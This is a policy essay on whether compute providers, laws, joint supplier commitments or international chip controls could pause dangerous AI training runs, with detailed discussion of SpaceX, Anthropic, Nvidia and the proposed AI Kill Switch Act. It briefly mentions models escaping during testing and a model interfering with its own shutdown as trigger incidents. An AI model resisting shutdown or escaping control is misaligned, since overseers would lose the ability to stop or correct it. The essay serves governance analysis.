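Even if competition law allows a refusal, a provider still has to keep its contract. Once the initial periods are over, SpaceX can end Anthropic's leases for any reason with 90 days' notice. Most American states read a duty of good faith into every contract, but courts rarely use it to take away a right the contract expressly grants. In *Carma Developers* (1992), California's Supreme Court allowed a landlord to end a lease to capture the profit its tenant hoped to make by subletting, because the lease said it could. Under a rule like that, Anthropic couldn't keep the machines simply by proving that SpaceX wanted them for Grok.

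Anthropic might also point to Musk's promise on X in July never to cut the company off in a way that hurt it badly. But large companies' contracts normally exclude promises made outside the document, so the post probably wouldn't limit SpaceX's right to give notice.

A provider needs a harm clause if it wants to act faster than its notice period allows, or if its contract has no early exit, as with Anthropic's equipment leases connected with Broadcom. If the clause applies when the developer "causes serious harm", the provider has to prove the harm, and if it acts but can't prove it, it has broken the contract. If the clause applies when the provider "believes" there is a serious danger, a court would mostly ask whether the belief was honest, and in some states whether it was reasonable. That would give the developer little protection, so it might refuse to sign. Both sides could predict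 the result more easily if the clause depended on a named evaluator's test.

A provider could also break the contract and pay damages. Suppose SpaceX cut Anthropic off immediately when it could have given 90 days' notice, and Anthropic rented similar machines elsewhere for 50 per cent more. On a rent of $3.1 billion a month, the extra cost would be about $4.7 billion over three months. A court would probably not award extra rent beyond that period, because SpaceX could lawfully have ended the lease by then. Anthropic might also claim the profits it lost from a delayed model, but contracts of this kind often exclude lost profits or cap total damages. A provider that sincerely expected a catastrophe might be willing to pay that much to prevent it.

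Anthropic could ask a judge to keep the machines running during the lawsuit, as Parler did. If compute was so scarce that Anthropic couldn't find replacements at any price, it would have a better argument than Parler had that money couldn't repair the damage. The judge would also consider the public interest, so SpaceX would need to produce its evidence of danger within days.

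## Could a private firm keep such a lead?

A compute provider must add capacity as fast as its competitors to stay ahead, and its biggest customers are spending heavily on alternatives. Nvidia has still remained the largest chip supplier since 2023. But even if a provider keeps its lead, it could lose the freedom to use it for safety. In November 2026, President Trump helped decide who would run Nvidia, two months after he had rejected a slowdown.

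### Supplier shares since 2023

Nvidia's share of the new computing power sold, by Epoch AI's figures, fell from about 85 per cent in 2023 to about 61 per cent in the first three quarters of 2024, mostly because Epoch began counting more companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* tracks only Nvidia and Google in 2023 and adds AMD, Amazon and Huawei from 2024.

The figures from 2024 onwards are easier to compare. Those for late 2025 come from Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, which also counts in H100-equivalents.

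| Chip designer | Share of new compute, first three quarters of 2024 | Share, last quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61% | 66% |
| Google | 13% | 22% |
| Amazon | 12% | 5% |
| AMD | 10% | 5% |
| Huawei | 4% | 3% |

Nvidia's share rose slightly over this period and Google's rose more. Amazon's and AMD's fell, although Epoch is less sure of its Amazon estimates than of any others. Google also gained on Nvidia, whose share of the total compute sold by the two companies fell from 85 per cent in 2023 to 75 per cent in the last quarter of 2025.

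Google seems to have kept its share since then. Broadcom, which helps Google design and produce its TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the second quarter's figure, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If total sales kept doubling every nine months, they reached the equivalent of about 9 million H100s that quarter, and TPUs again made up about 22 per cent.

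The five largest owners' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates, but the firm with the largest single site keeps changing. SpaceX's Colossus 1 became the largest in September 2024, and Amazon's Project Rainier campus overtook it the following June. Microsoft and Meta have also had the largest site, according to Epoch AI, and by November 2026 the largest was SpaceX's Colossus 2. The size of the largest site doubles about every seven months, so if the current leader stopped growing, it would be half the size of the new leader after about that long.

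### Customers' own chips and data centres

OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to depend less on their current suppliers. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026), Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts in September 2026 that both developers would eventually run their own data centres, as Amazon and Google do.

Broadcom has begun shipping OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeno, which Tan says can run frontier models at half the cost of a GPU. He expects OpenAI to install 1.3 gigawatts of them in 2027 and eventually more than 5 gigawatts, including the next version. Tan's comparisons with Nvidia's chips are about inference, but if Nvidia refused to sell OpenAI more GPUs, OpenAI could serve users on Jalapeno and keep its existing GPUs for training.

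Tan expects to deliver 1 gigawatt of TPUs to Anthropic in 2026 and another 5 in 2027, and thinks 10 more are possible in 2028. This is a seller's forecast, and it goes well beyond what Anthropic has announced. Tan also warned that customers might not have buildings ready for all the chips he ships, and that a memory shortage could cause delays. At least part of the money is in place, since the Apollo and Blackstone financing for Anthropic's TPUs closed in June. The two firms have also arranged with Broadcom to support more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028.

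Anthropic has also spread its rented capacity across more providers. thezvi notes that it has agreed to spend up to $86 billion on Nvidia chips at Nscale and Lambda. Both are specialist cloud companies that don't sell a rival to Claude, so they have less reason than Google or SpaceX to want Anthropic to fall behind.

These moves will make OpenAI less dependent on Nvidia but more dependent on Broadcom, which already helps make the TPUs that Google and Anthropic use. If Tan's forecasts are right, Broadcom could affect three of the leading developers by withholding new chips, though like Nvidia it couldn't stop chips it had already delivered from running.

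### Does using the power destroy it?

When a provider cuts off one customer, the others see that it could do the same to them. They sign their next contracts elsewhere, the provider's market share falls, and its next threat is weaker. If this argument is right, a provider can use its power for safety only a few times before losing that power.

Fast growth makes it easy for customers to leave. Suppose a provider supplies 30 per cent of a developer's compute, and the developer's total doubles in nine months. If the developer rents all its additional capacity from other companies, the provider's share falls to 15 per cent without the developer cancelling anything. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025, and at that rate the provider's share would fall to 7.5 per cent in a year.

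The best evidence for the argument comes from China. American export controls forced Nvidia to stop selling its H20 chip there in April 2025, which halved its share of the Chinese market, according to Sims in *Trump briefly considered breaking up Nvidia to spur competition, then backed off*. The US government soon allowed sales again, partly because officials hoped to keep Chinese buyers reliant on American chips and slow China's development of its own. By then Chinese firms had good reason to distrust American supply, and Huawei soon became their main source of new compute. But China's government was also promoting domestic chips, so the cut-off wasn't the only cause of the switch to Huawei.

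There is less evidence that American developers are reacting to threats. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers might favour their own models, but Tan attributes the developers' plans to their need for cheaper chips and more capacity. Anthropic made its $110 billion agreement with Amazon in April 2026, a month before Musk first wrote about reclaiming the compute. Afterwards, Anthropic agreed to rent far more from SpaceX.

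Musk's threat therefore didn't drive Anthropic away, at least while compute was scarce and the leases were easy to leave. An actual cut-off would probably have a much larger effect. Google could end its contract with SpaceX from 2027, and any developer considering SpaceX's planned capacity would have to allow for the risk of losing it.

A provider could limit the damage by publishing its conditions and letting an outside evaluator apply them. A developer that expected to pass would have less reason to look for another provider than one whose access to compute depended on Musk's opinion of it. A provider that believed a particular run would lead to catastrophe might also accept losing its customers afterwards, so the argument is stronger against a policy that has to work for years.

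### Cheaper training

Training a model to a given standard also gets cheaper every year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute this to chips that do more computation per dollar and algorithms that need less of it. Training a program to classify pictures in a standard test with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

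By one estimate, AI chip performance per dollar doubles about every two years. If better algorithms also halve the compute needed for a given capability every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the cost of that capability halves every six months (1/24 + 1/8 = 1/6). A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget could then match the leader's current model in about 20 months (6 × log₂(10) ≈ 19.9).

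As training costs fall, more developers can afford any given capability, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. But the same savings let the leader train a better model with the money it already spends, which they call the performance effect. By the time a follower catches up with today's model, the leader has had 20 months to improve on it. The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

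A provider can therefore delay a developer by refusing it compute. On the same figures, a developer that permanently lost a third of its training budget would reach each new capability about three and a half months later. Governments and other companies could use that time to prepare defences. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leaders' better models could help, for instance by detecting cyberattacks. They also warn that some capabilities favour the attacker. A leading model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model had helped someone design.

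The leader's advantage can disappear if better performance stops being useful. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy by the early 2000s, so a company with a hundred times the compute gained almost nothing from it. If a dangerous task has a similar ceiling, followers will eventually do it as well as the leader, and a provider that supplies only the leaders will have no influence over the followers.

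The model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant and that everyone can use the same algorithms. In practice the leaders have raised their spending faster and keep some of their methods secret, so followers may take longer than 20 months to catch up. But if a developer publishes its model's weights, everyone gets that model's capabilities at once, so followers may catch up immediately.

### Paying for the build-out

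A firm can also lose its lead by running out of money. AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The Tech Portal's *Jensen Huang is back as Nvidia CEO* (2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell from a record of $243.37 on 6 October to $125.53 on 20 November. Part of the fall came from a crisis over Nvidia's leadership, and the shares recovered to $165.05 the next trading day. But Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* reports that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had also entered a correction, which usually means a fall of at least 10 per cent from its peak.

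Falling share prices most hurt companies that need new money to keep building. SpaceX's cash would cover less than a quarter of what Cape Fear Advisors estimates its 2027 plan would cost. It would have to raise most of the rest from lenders and shareholders, who may demand better terms or refuse. Google, Amazon and Microsoft can pay for much more of their construction with profits from other businesses, so a long slump would probably strengthen them at SpaceX's expense.

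Anthropic, which rents compute from SpaceX, has more cash than SpaceX does. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi. Like SpaceX, it is still vulnerable to a slump, because its revenue depends on how much customers use Claude, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. NDTV Profit reports that the prospectus warns of possible defaults if growth is slower than expected. A default would leave providers with idle machines when compute was already plentiful, and refusing to supply a developer restrains it least under those conditions.

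### Who controls the provider

A provider that kept its lead could still stop using it for safety. Shareholders who thought refusing a customer was too expensive could sell their shares or vote for new directors. Nvidia's investors showed in November how much they can care about who is in charge. After Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive, prominent investors urged the board not to rush into choosing a successor, and the shares rose 31 per cent on the day he returned. A chief executive who had just refused a customer worth tens of billions of dollars might not get the same support.

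Musk has enough votes to ignore such pressure. But he could also drop his safety condition without asking other shareholders, and nothing SpaceX has published would bind whoever controlled the company after him. Huang also co-founded his company, Nvidia, yet its board accepted his resignation and at first refused to take him back. A safety policy would therefore depend more on the directors at Nvidia than at SpaceX, where it would depend almost entirely on Musk.

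Companies can try to make a policy outlast the people who chose it. Anthropic, for example, has a trust that elects most of its directors, while the company's founders hold a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters. According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which looks like a sound governance body but not one focused on AI safety. A compute provider could adopt a stricter version that required an independent trust's consent before the company dropped its safety conditions.

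Nvidia has done something similar on a smaller scale. On 17 November, under an interim chief executive, it set up a board committee on national security and export controls. Mint's *Nvidia brings back Jensen Huang as CEO amid China ‘spy’ affair row* reports that only independent directors sit on the committee and that Nvidia is also looking for a chief compliance officer. Nvidia kept both plans after Huang returned. However, the committee deals with rules the government enforces, and a company can abandon a voluntary safety policy much more easily.

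Rent from rivals also gives SpaceX a reason not to restrain them. At the full rate, a year of Anthropic's payments would cover about a sixth of the estimated cost of SpaceX's expansion in 2027. If SpaceX ended the leases, it would have less money for the data centres that are supposed to give it a lead.

### Pressure from the state

The US government can also punish a company for restraint. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions.

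Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the Pentagon, so a ban that broad would have cut Anthropic off from most of its compute. But Anthropic said the formal designation covered only the use of Claude in work on Pentagon contracts. Providers evidently kept supplying Anthropic, and SpaceX, also a military contractor, became one of them that May.

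A federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But in September 2026 an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. If the military relied on a developer's models, the government could make much the same argument about a cloud provider that reserved the right to stop that developer's training.

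The government has also pressured chip suppliers. In July 2025 Trump said he had considered breaking up Nvidia but had learned that new competitors would need years to catch up. The next month he demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign, then praised him after they met a few days later. Observer's *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Caught in Bizarre Crossfire of Trump’s China Standoff* (2025) reports that Trump also required Nvidia and AMD to hand over 15 per cent of their revenue from chips sold to China in return for export licences.

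Trump's intervention at Nvidia in November 2026 went further. Huang resigned on 12 November, and five days later the chairman told investors that the board didn't intend to reinstate him. Trump then lobbied for his return in public and in private, according to WPXI's *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia caps a comeback bid* (2026). On 23 November, Nvidia announced that the board had voted unanimously to take him back. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, Fortune, 2026) confirms the reversal.

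Nvidia acknowledged that senior officials had given the board "input", which left it confident that Huang's return posed no national security risk. Trump told CNBC, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do." *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) quotes the White House as saying Trump had been "totally involved" and describes a Semafor report that he joined a board meeting by phone.

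The directors had other reasons to change their minds. Nvidia's shares had lost 14 per cent in one day, more than 180,000 people had signed a petition for Huang's return, and some directors had reportedly wanted him back all along. Trump may have claimed more credit than he deserved, but he took part in choosing the head of the world's largest AI chip supplier even though he had no vote at Nvidia.

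Nobody has reported that Trump asked for anything in return, or that the episode had anything to do with training runs. But Nvidia needs export licences from his administration, and its chief executive now owes him a favour. If Nvidia wanted to withhold chips from an American developer for safety, it would have to expect pressure from Trump, who thinks the country must win the AI race. Officials can also push for more caution, as they did in June when the government ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5. In both cases, officials' views of the danger could matter more than the provider's.

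### Data centres in orbit

The strongest reason to think one firm could build a lasting lead is the prospect of putting compute in space. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in a 2026 essay that companies could be building much of their new compute there in the 2030s. Google, SpaceX and several start-ups are working on it. One start-up, Starcloud, already runs an H100 in orbit and plans 88,000 satellites with 20 gigawatts of compute.

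In the design Leicht describes, each satellite carries a rack of AI chips and exchanges data with its neighbours. The satellites fly 500 to 600 kilometres up, in an orbit that keeps them in sunlight all day, so their solar panels produce four times as much energy as they would on the ground. A company could mass-produce the satellites without waiting for land, a grid connection or the consent of people living nearby. If it was already good at making and launching satellites, it could add compute steadily while its competitors waited for building permits.

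SpaceX would be well placed to do this, because it builds both rockets and satellites. It might also gain a new hold over competitors. Google makes its own chips and owns its data centres, but it might have to buy launches from SpaceX to put TPUs in orbit. Leicht worries that a country far ahead in launches could monopolise business in space, and that debris from any attack on its satellites would make it harder for others to launch their own.

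Moving data centres into space would free a company from local politics but make it more dependent on the federal government. States and counties can now influence a data centre through its power supply and building permits. Leicht expects that influence to move to the few places with rocket launch sites and to the federal agencies that regulate spaceflight and radio signals. One of those places is Starbase, Texas, a town that SpaceX largely controls and whose mayor is a company executive.

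Officials also couldn't send someone to switch off a satellite in orbit. Leicht therefore wants governments to require a remote off switch before companies launch enough compute to be dangerous. Governments would control the switch, so they could stop a training run even if the satellites' owner objected.

Perhaps none of this will happen. Leicht lists launch costs, cooling, repairs and fast connections between satellites as unsolved problems, and assumes for the sake of argument that engineers will solve them. He estimates that each gigawatt would take 250 launches, so putting the 10 gigawatts SpaceX hopes to add in 2027 into orbit would take 2,500, or about seven a day for a year.

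Training would be harder to move into orbit than inference, because the chips in a large training run have to exchange so much data. Even if the engineering works, Leicht expects training in space to be "fringe but doable" in the 2030s. A company that dominated orbital compute might at first have more control over how developers run their models than over how they train them.

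## Would a legal duty or a joint commitment work better than one firm's discretion?

The biggest weakness of relying on one firm's discretion is that a developer can take its training run to another supplier. A law that bound every compute provider would fix this and give the developer somewhere to appeal. But the United States has no such law, and the shutdown bill now before Congress mostly concerns models already on sale. Suppliers could agree on shared conditions without waiting for Congress, though the agreement would bind only those that signed. An international system would cover the most developers but is the furthest from existing.

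### Law enforced through every provider

Heim and colleagues describe four roles that a law could give compute providers:

- A securer protects the developer's model and data from thieves, and its own data centres from attack.
- A record keeper stores information on who used how much compute, so that officials can look for unreported training runs and trace who was responsible after an incident.
- A verifier checks who its customers are and whether they have told the regulator the truth, for instance about the size of a run.
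- An enforcer limits or cuts off a customer that has broken the rules.

Providers already secure their buildings and keep billing records for commercial reasons, so a law would make the most difference to verification and enforcement. In both, the provider would apply a rule someone else wrote. SpaceX would only have to check whether the regulator had approved Anthropic's next training run, not judge whether the run was dangerous, so its interest in Grok would matter much less.

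Security matters for restraint too, because pausing a run leaves the half-trained model in a saved file, and anyone who stole the file could finish the training elsewhere.

Heim and colleagues want the rules to apply when a company trains on its own machines, so that Google couldn't avoid them by classing Gemini's training as internal use. Because Google would then be checking itself, a regulator would need outside auditors for that training. Heim and colleagues also warn that developers could move to countries with weaker oversight unless other governments adopted similar rules.

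### What lawmakers have tried

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained highly capable models and to verify those customers' identities. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 but hadn't finalized it when the order ended a year later. The rule would have left out American customers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Heim and colleagues wanted to include them because a dangerous training run could just as easily start in the United States.

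California's legislature went further in 2024 with a bill called SB 1047. It covered anyone operating a cluster capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, which is about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit peak. When a customer rented enough compute to train one of the largest models, the bill required the operator to record the customer's identity and business purpose and assess whether the customer planned to train such a model. The operator also had to be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was using to train or run models, but the bill set no test for when to do so.

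Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. The law California passed in 2025 puts safety duties on developers but leaves out SB 1047's duties on cluster operators.

The main proposal in Congress for a shutdown power is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026, the same week that OpenAI disclosed the hack of Hugging Face, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). The bill would require companies to be able to stop a model's inference, cut off its users and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a "covered incident", such as a model interfering with its own shutdown, or unintended behaviour that killed ten people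 or did $100 million of damage.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, which is about 11 per cent of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A very confident company might pay that for a few weeks, although the Attorney General could take it to court.

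The bill would do little about training. It covers companies that offer a model to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. Amazon might be covered for the Claude models it sells on its cloud, but SpaceX would not be covered for renting machines to Anthropic. A half-trained model has no outside customers, and the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. Even the Hugging Face hack might not have been covered, because the models involved were experimental and escaped during testing. The Secretary would have to update the definitions every year, so a later rule might cover cloud providers, but that would depend on who was Secretary.

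In late November the bill was still in committee. Lieu had just become chair of the House Democratic caucus and wanted Congress to pass it before the new session, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring finds support in both parties for mandatory safety rules for frontier developers, but thinks divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain.

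A British proposal, *Alex Sobel's amendment*, is aimed more directly at compute providers. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems inside them, during an "AI security or operational emergency". Lord Clement-Jones has made a similar proposal in the House of Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Shutting a data centre would stop any training there, but the largest sites Anthropic rents are in the United States, where a British minister couldn't order a shutdown.

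Amodei's November essay comes closer to a rule about training itself. He suggests that Congress could limit the compute that companies use to improve their models, or forbid them to train a model beyond a certain level of capability without matching safeguards. He prefers the second approach and would let a regulator set the levels, according to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*. A provider couldn't measure a model's capability, but it could refuse to start a training run until the developer produced a certificate from the regulator.

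Who writes such a rule affects how neutral it is. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, now co-chair of Trump's council of science advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than start-ups can. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok replied that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas the argument over AI is public and most voters distrust the industry. A high compute threshold would also spare most start-ups, but Amodei hasn't said how high it should be, so it is too early to tell whom his plan would burden.

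### A joint commitment by suppliers

Suppliers could act sooner by putting the same safety terms in all their contracts. They would need to agree on what triggers a pause and appoint an independent judge to decide when a training run has met those conditions. If the judge found that it had, every supplier that had signed the agreement would stop hosting the run.

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a suitable trigger, which it calls a tripwire capability. A company decides in advance which ability would be dangerous, such as expert help with weapons of mass destruction, and what protections a model with that ability would need. Suppliers could write this into their contracts, so that training stops when a model reaches that capability and resumes when the protections are in place.

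Several compute suppliers already have safety policies for their own models. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve developers with published frontier safety policies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. A joint commitment would extend such rules to the models that the suppliers' customers train.

The nearest thing to a joint commitment so far is the accord that Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, to have an internal team and an outside auditor check those controls, and to send the results to an independent board committee. The accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditor (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding"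 and said he might appoint about ten people to watch over it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

None of its four steps concerns the supply of compute. Amazon and Microsoft, the largest suppliers of Anthropic and OpenAI, didn't sign it. Google, Meta and SpaceX did, but together they owned only about 39 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to figures for the end of 2025. The companies did promise to meet regularly to set standards, and those meetings would be an obvious place to discuss terms for supplying compute.

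Competition law makes any such discussion risky. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini have already sued the developers, alleging that September's endorsements of a slowdown were an illegal agreement. Suppliers would be much safer if Congress authorised the arrangement first, but they would lose much of the speed that makes a voluntary commitment attractive.

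### What DNA companies do

Companies that make DNA to order have kept a similar commitment for years. Customers choose the genetic sequence, so a criminal could try to order parts of a dangerous virus. In 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members compare orders with a database of dangerous organisms and check who the customers are. If an order looks suspicious, an expert reviews it, and the company can refuse to fill it or report the customer.

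The consortium estimates that its members have about 80 per cent of the world's commercial capacity for making genes. That is impressive for a voluntary scheme, but a determined customer can still go elsewhere. If compute suppliers achieved the same coverage, the remaining 20 per cent would have come to about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Anthropic couldn't have rented all of that, but less than a third of it would have matched what Anthropic was using.

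Screening also misses dangerous orders. In October 2023, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt ordered lightly disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent the DNA. A customer can also divide an order among several companies so that none sees enough to be suspicious, much as a developer could split a training run between cloud providers.

The American government tried to strengthen the scheme in 2024 by requiring researchers with federal funding to buy from companies that screen. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules. Government buying power was a sensible way to reward careful suppliers without a new law. Officials could do the same for compute by renting only from clouds that accept common safety terms.

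DNA companies have an easier task than compute suppliers would. They can check a whole order before shipping anything, and they can compare it with the sequences of known viruses, whereas nobody has a list of dangerous training runs. They usually lose little by refusing an order, while SpaceX would be refusing a customer that provides a third of its revenue. They also rarely compete with the laboratories they supply. Their experience is therefore good evidence that competitors can maintain a cheap safety check for more than fifteen years, but weak evidence that competitors would give up their largest customers.

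### International control of chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes making access to advanced chips depend on accepting oversight, which would begin within each country. At first, developers would have to notify the government before a frontier training run. Later they would have to show that the run was acceptably safe, and eventually they would need approval to start. Auditors would receive reports from the largest data centres and could test random chips for undeclared work. The government would halt runs that broke the rules and could punish both the developer and the data centre.

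A new international agency would then certify each country's system, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. Countries without certification couldn't import advanced chips. Belfield thinks this could work because so few firms make the chips. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while the controlled nuclear goods he uses for comparison each have 6 to 59 manufacturers.

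This would leave a developer fewer places to escape to than any American law could. Governments would also make the decision, so Nvidia would be following a published rule when it refused a sale. But the incentive is weaker for a country that makes its own chips, as China increasingly does. He also acknowledges that the case for his plan would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training distributed across many sites, made large clusters less necessary.

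*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent any training run above an agreed number of FLOP. The system would combine limits built into chips, a register that tracks each chip from the factory to its user, and legal controls on production and export. The paper compares it to income tax, where the tax code sets the rates, employers withhold the money before workers receive it, and auditors check afterwards.

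They limit training compute because a safety test can find only the dangers its designers thought of. A run above the limit would be forbidden even if the model passed every test. An expert panel would keep lowering the limit as algorithms improved. A compute limit avoids arguments about whether a particular developer is careful enough, but it would also stop a careful developer from training a large and harmless model. They don't assume governments are willing to build the system, and several of the chip functions it needs don't exist yet.

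Governments are discussing a much looser arrangement. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" under which humans would keep control of AI, developers would report incidents and independent experts could check their work. None of the four guardrails in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* mentions chips or pausing a training run. Burnham hopes the G20 countries will sign the compact in November 2027. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

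In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about both domestic regulation and international agreement, but less so about domestic regulation. He adds that political will could change dramatically once AI starts to transform people's lives. If it does, the limits will be technical, and governments that have already tested chip registers and inspections will be able to act years before those that haven't.

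### Who could abuse the power?

A system that can stop any dangerous training run can also stop harmless ones. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that officials were unlikely to stop real emergencies with the AI Kill Switch Act and "far more likely" to misuse it. Anthropic's disputes with the government in 2026, over Fable 5 and military use of Claude, give his view some support. If officials had authority over every compute provider, they could threaten to cut off all of a developer's compute in a similar dispute.

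One firm's discretion also concentrates power, with fewer checks. According to the Associated Press, Senator Elizabeth Warren argues that Huang's conduct at Nvidia shows why technology executives can't be trusted to regulate themselves. Musk could end Anthropic's leases without giving a reason or hearing the company's side. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult other departments, report to Congress and defend the order in court.

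That answer is good on procedure, but it overlooks how much compute Musk and a regulator could each take away. A bad decision by Musk would cut off at most a third of Anthropic's compute, and Anthropic could look for more elsewhere, whereas the same mistake by a regulator with authority over every American provider would cut off nearly all of it and leave Anthropic nowhere to go. That reach makes a law effective against a reckless developer but also more dangerous in the wrong hands, so a law needs much stronger safeguards than a lease does.

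Some safeguards are fairly simple. According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), Amodei proposed in June 2026 that the government be allowed to block models only for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. His proposal also included protection against political favouritism. Congress could also require an independent evaluator's finding before any order, so that an official couldn't act on suspicion or dislike alone, and it could make orders expire. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no end date for orders, and an official can defeat a company's appeal to the Secretary by not answering it. If an order ended when the official didn't answer, the government would have to keep justifying it.

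### One dangerous run under four arrangements

Suppose a developer is 45 days into a 90-day training run on 100,000 chips that it rents from one provider. It also rents chips from two other providers. An outside evaluator tests a saved copy of the model and reports that the model can break into well-defended networks without human help. The developer thinks the test was unrealistic and wants to continue.

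The table assumes that each arrangement exists and works as its supporters intend. Nobody has settled the appeal process for suppliers or how the international system would handle a single training run, so the table's entries on those points are illustrations.

| Arrangement | Who learns of the report? | Who decides? | Who hears an appeal? | What happens at other suppliers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
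| One firm's discretion | The developer, and the provider only if the contract requires it | The provider's owner or chief executive | A court, but only if the provider breaks the contract | They can host the rest of the run |
| Law binding all providers | The developer and the regulator | The regulator | The regulator, then a court | They must refuse the run |
| Joint commitment | The developer and the suppliers' independent judge | The judge | A second panel named in the contracts | Members refuse the run, others can host it |
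| International system | The developer, its national regulator and the international agency | The national regulator | National courts | Suppliers in every certified country refuse the run |

If restraint depends on one firm's discretion, the provider may never see the report. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to assess risks during training and to share sensitive details with trusted parties, according to *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025). The promise mentions home governments but not compute providers. Even if the provider does find out, a 90-day notice period wouldn't end until day 135. A harm clause could let the provider act at once, but the developer could then load the saved copy of its model onto another provider's machines.

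Under a law, the regulator could order a pause at once and tell all three providers not to host the run. In June 2026 officials acted on Amazon's warning in about a day. If the law copied the timetable in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, the developer would have an answer from the regulator within a week. At $2 per chip-hour, a week's rent on 100,000 chips is about $34 million, and the developer could use some of them for inference in the meantime. A false alarm would therefore cost little compared with a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A court case lasting months would cost far more. The bill as written wouldn't help here, because the finding came from a structured test of a model that nobody outside the company was using.

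A joint commitment could work just as quickly, since the judge would already know the tripwire and the suppliers would already have agreed to act. The developer might also accept a bad result more readily from a judge with no models of its own to promote than from a competitor. The main weakness is that the developer could move the run to a supplier that hadn't signed, if that supplier had enough connected chips to spare. The members could respond only by refusing the developer's other work too, which would punish its ordinary users.

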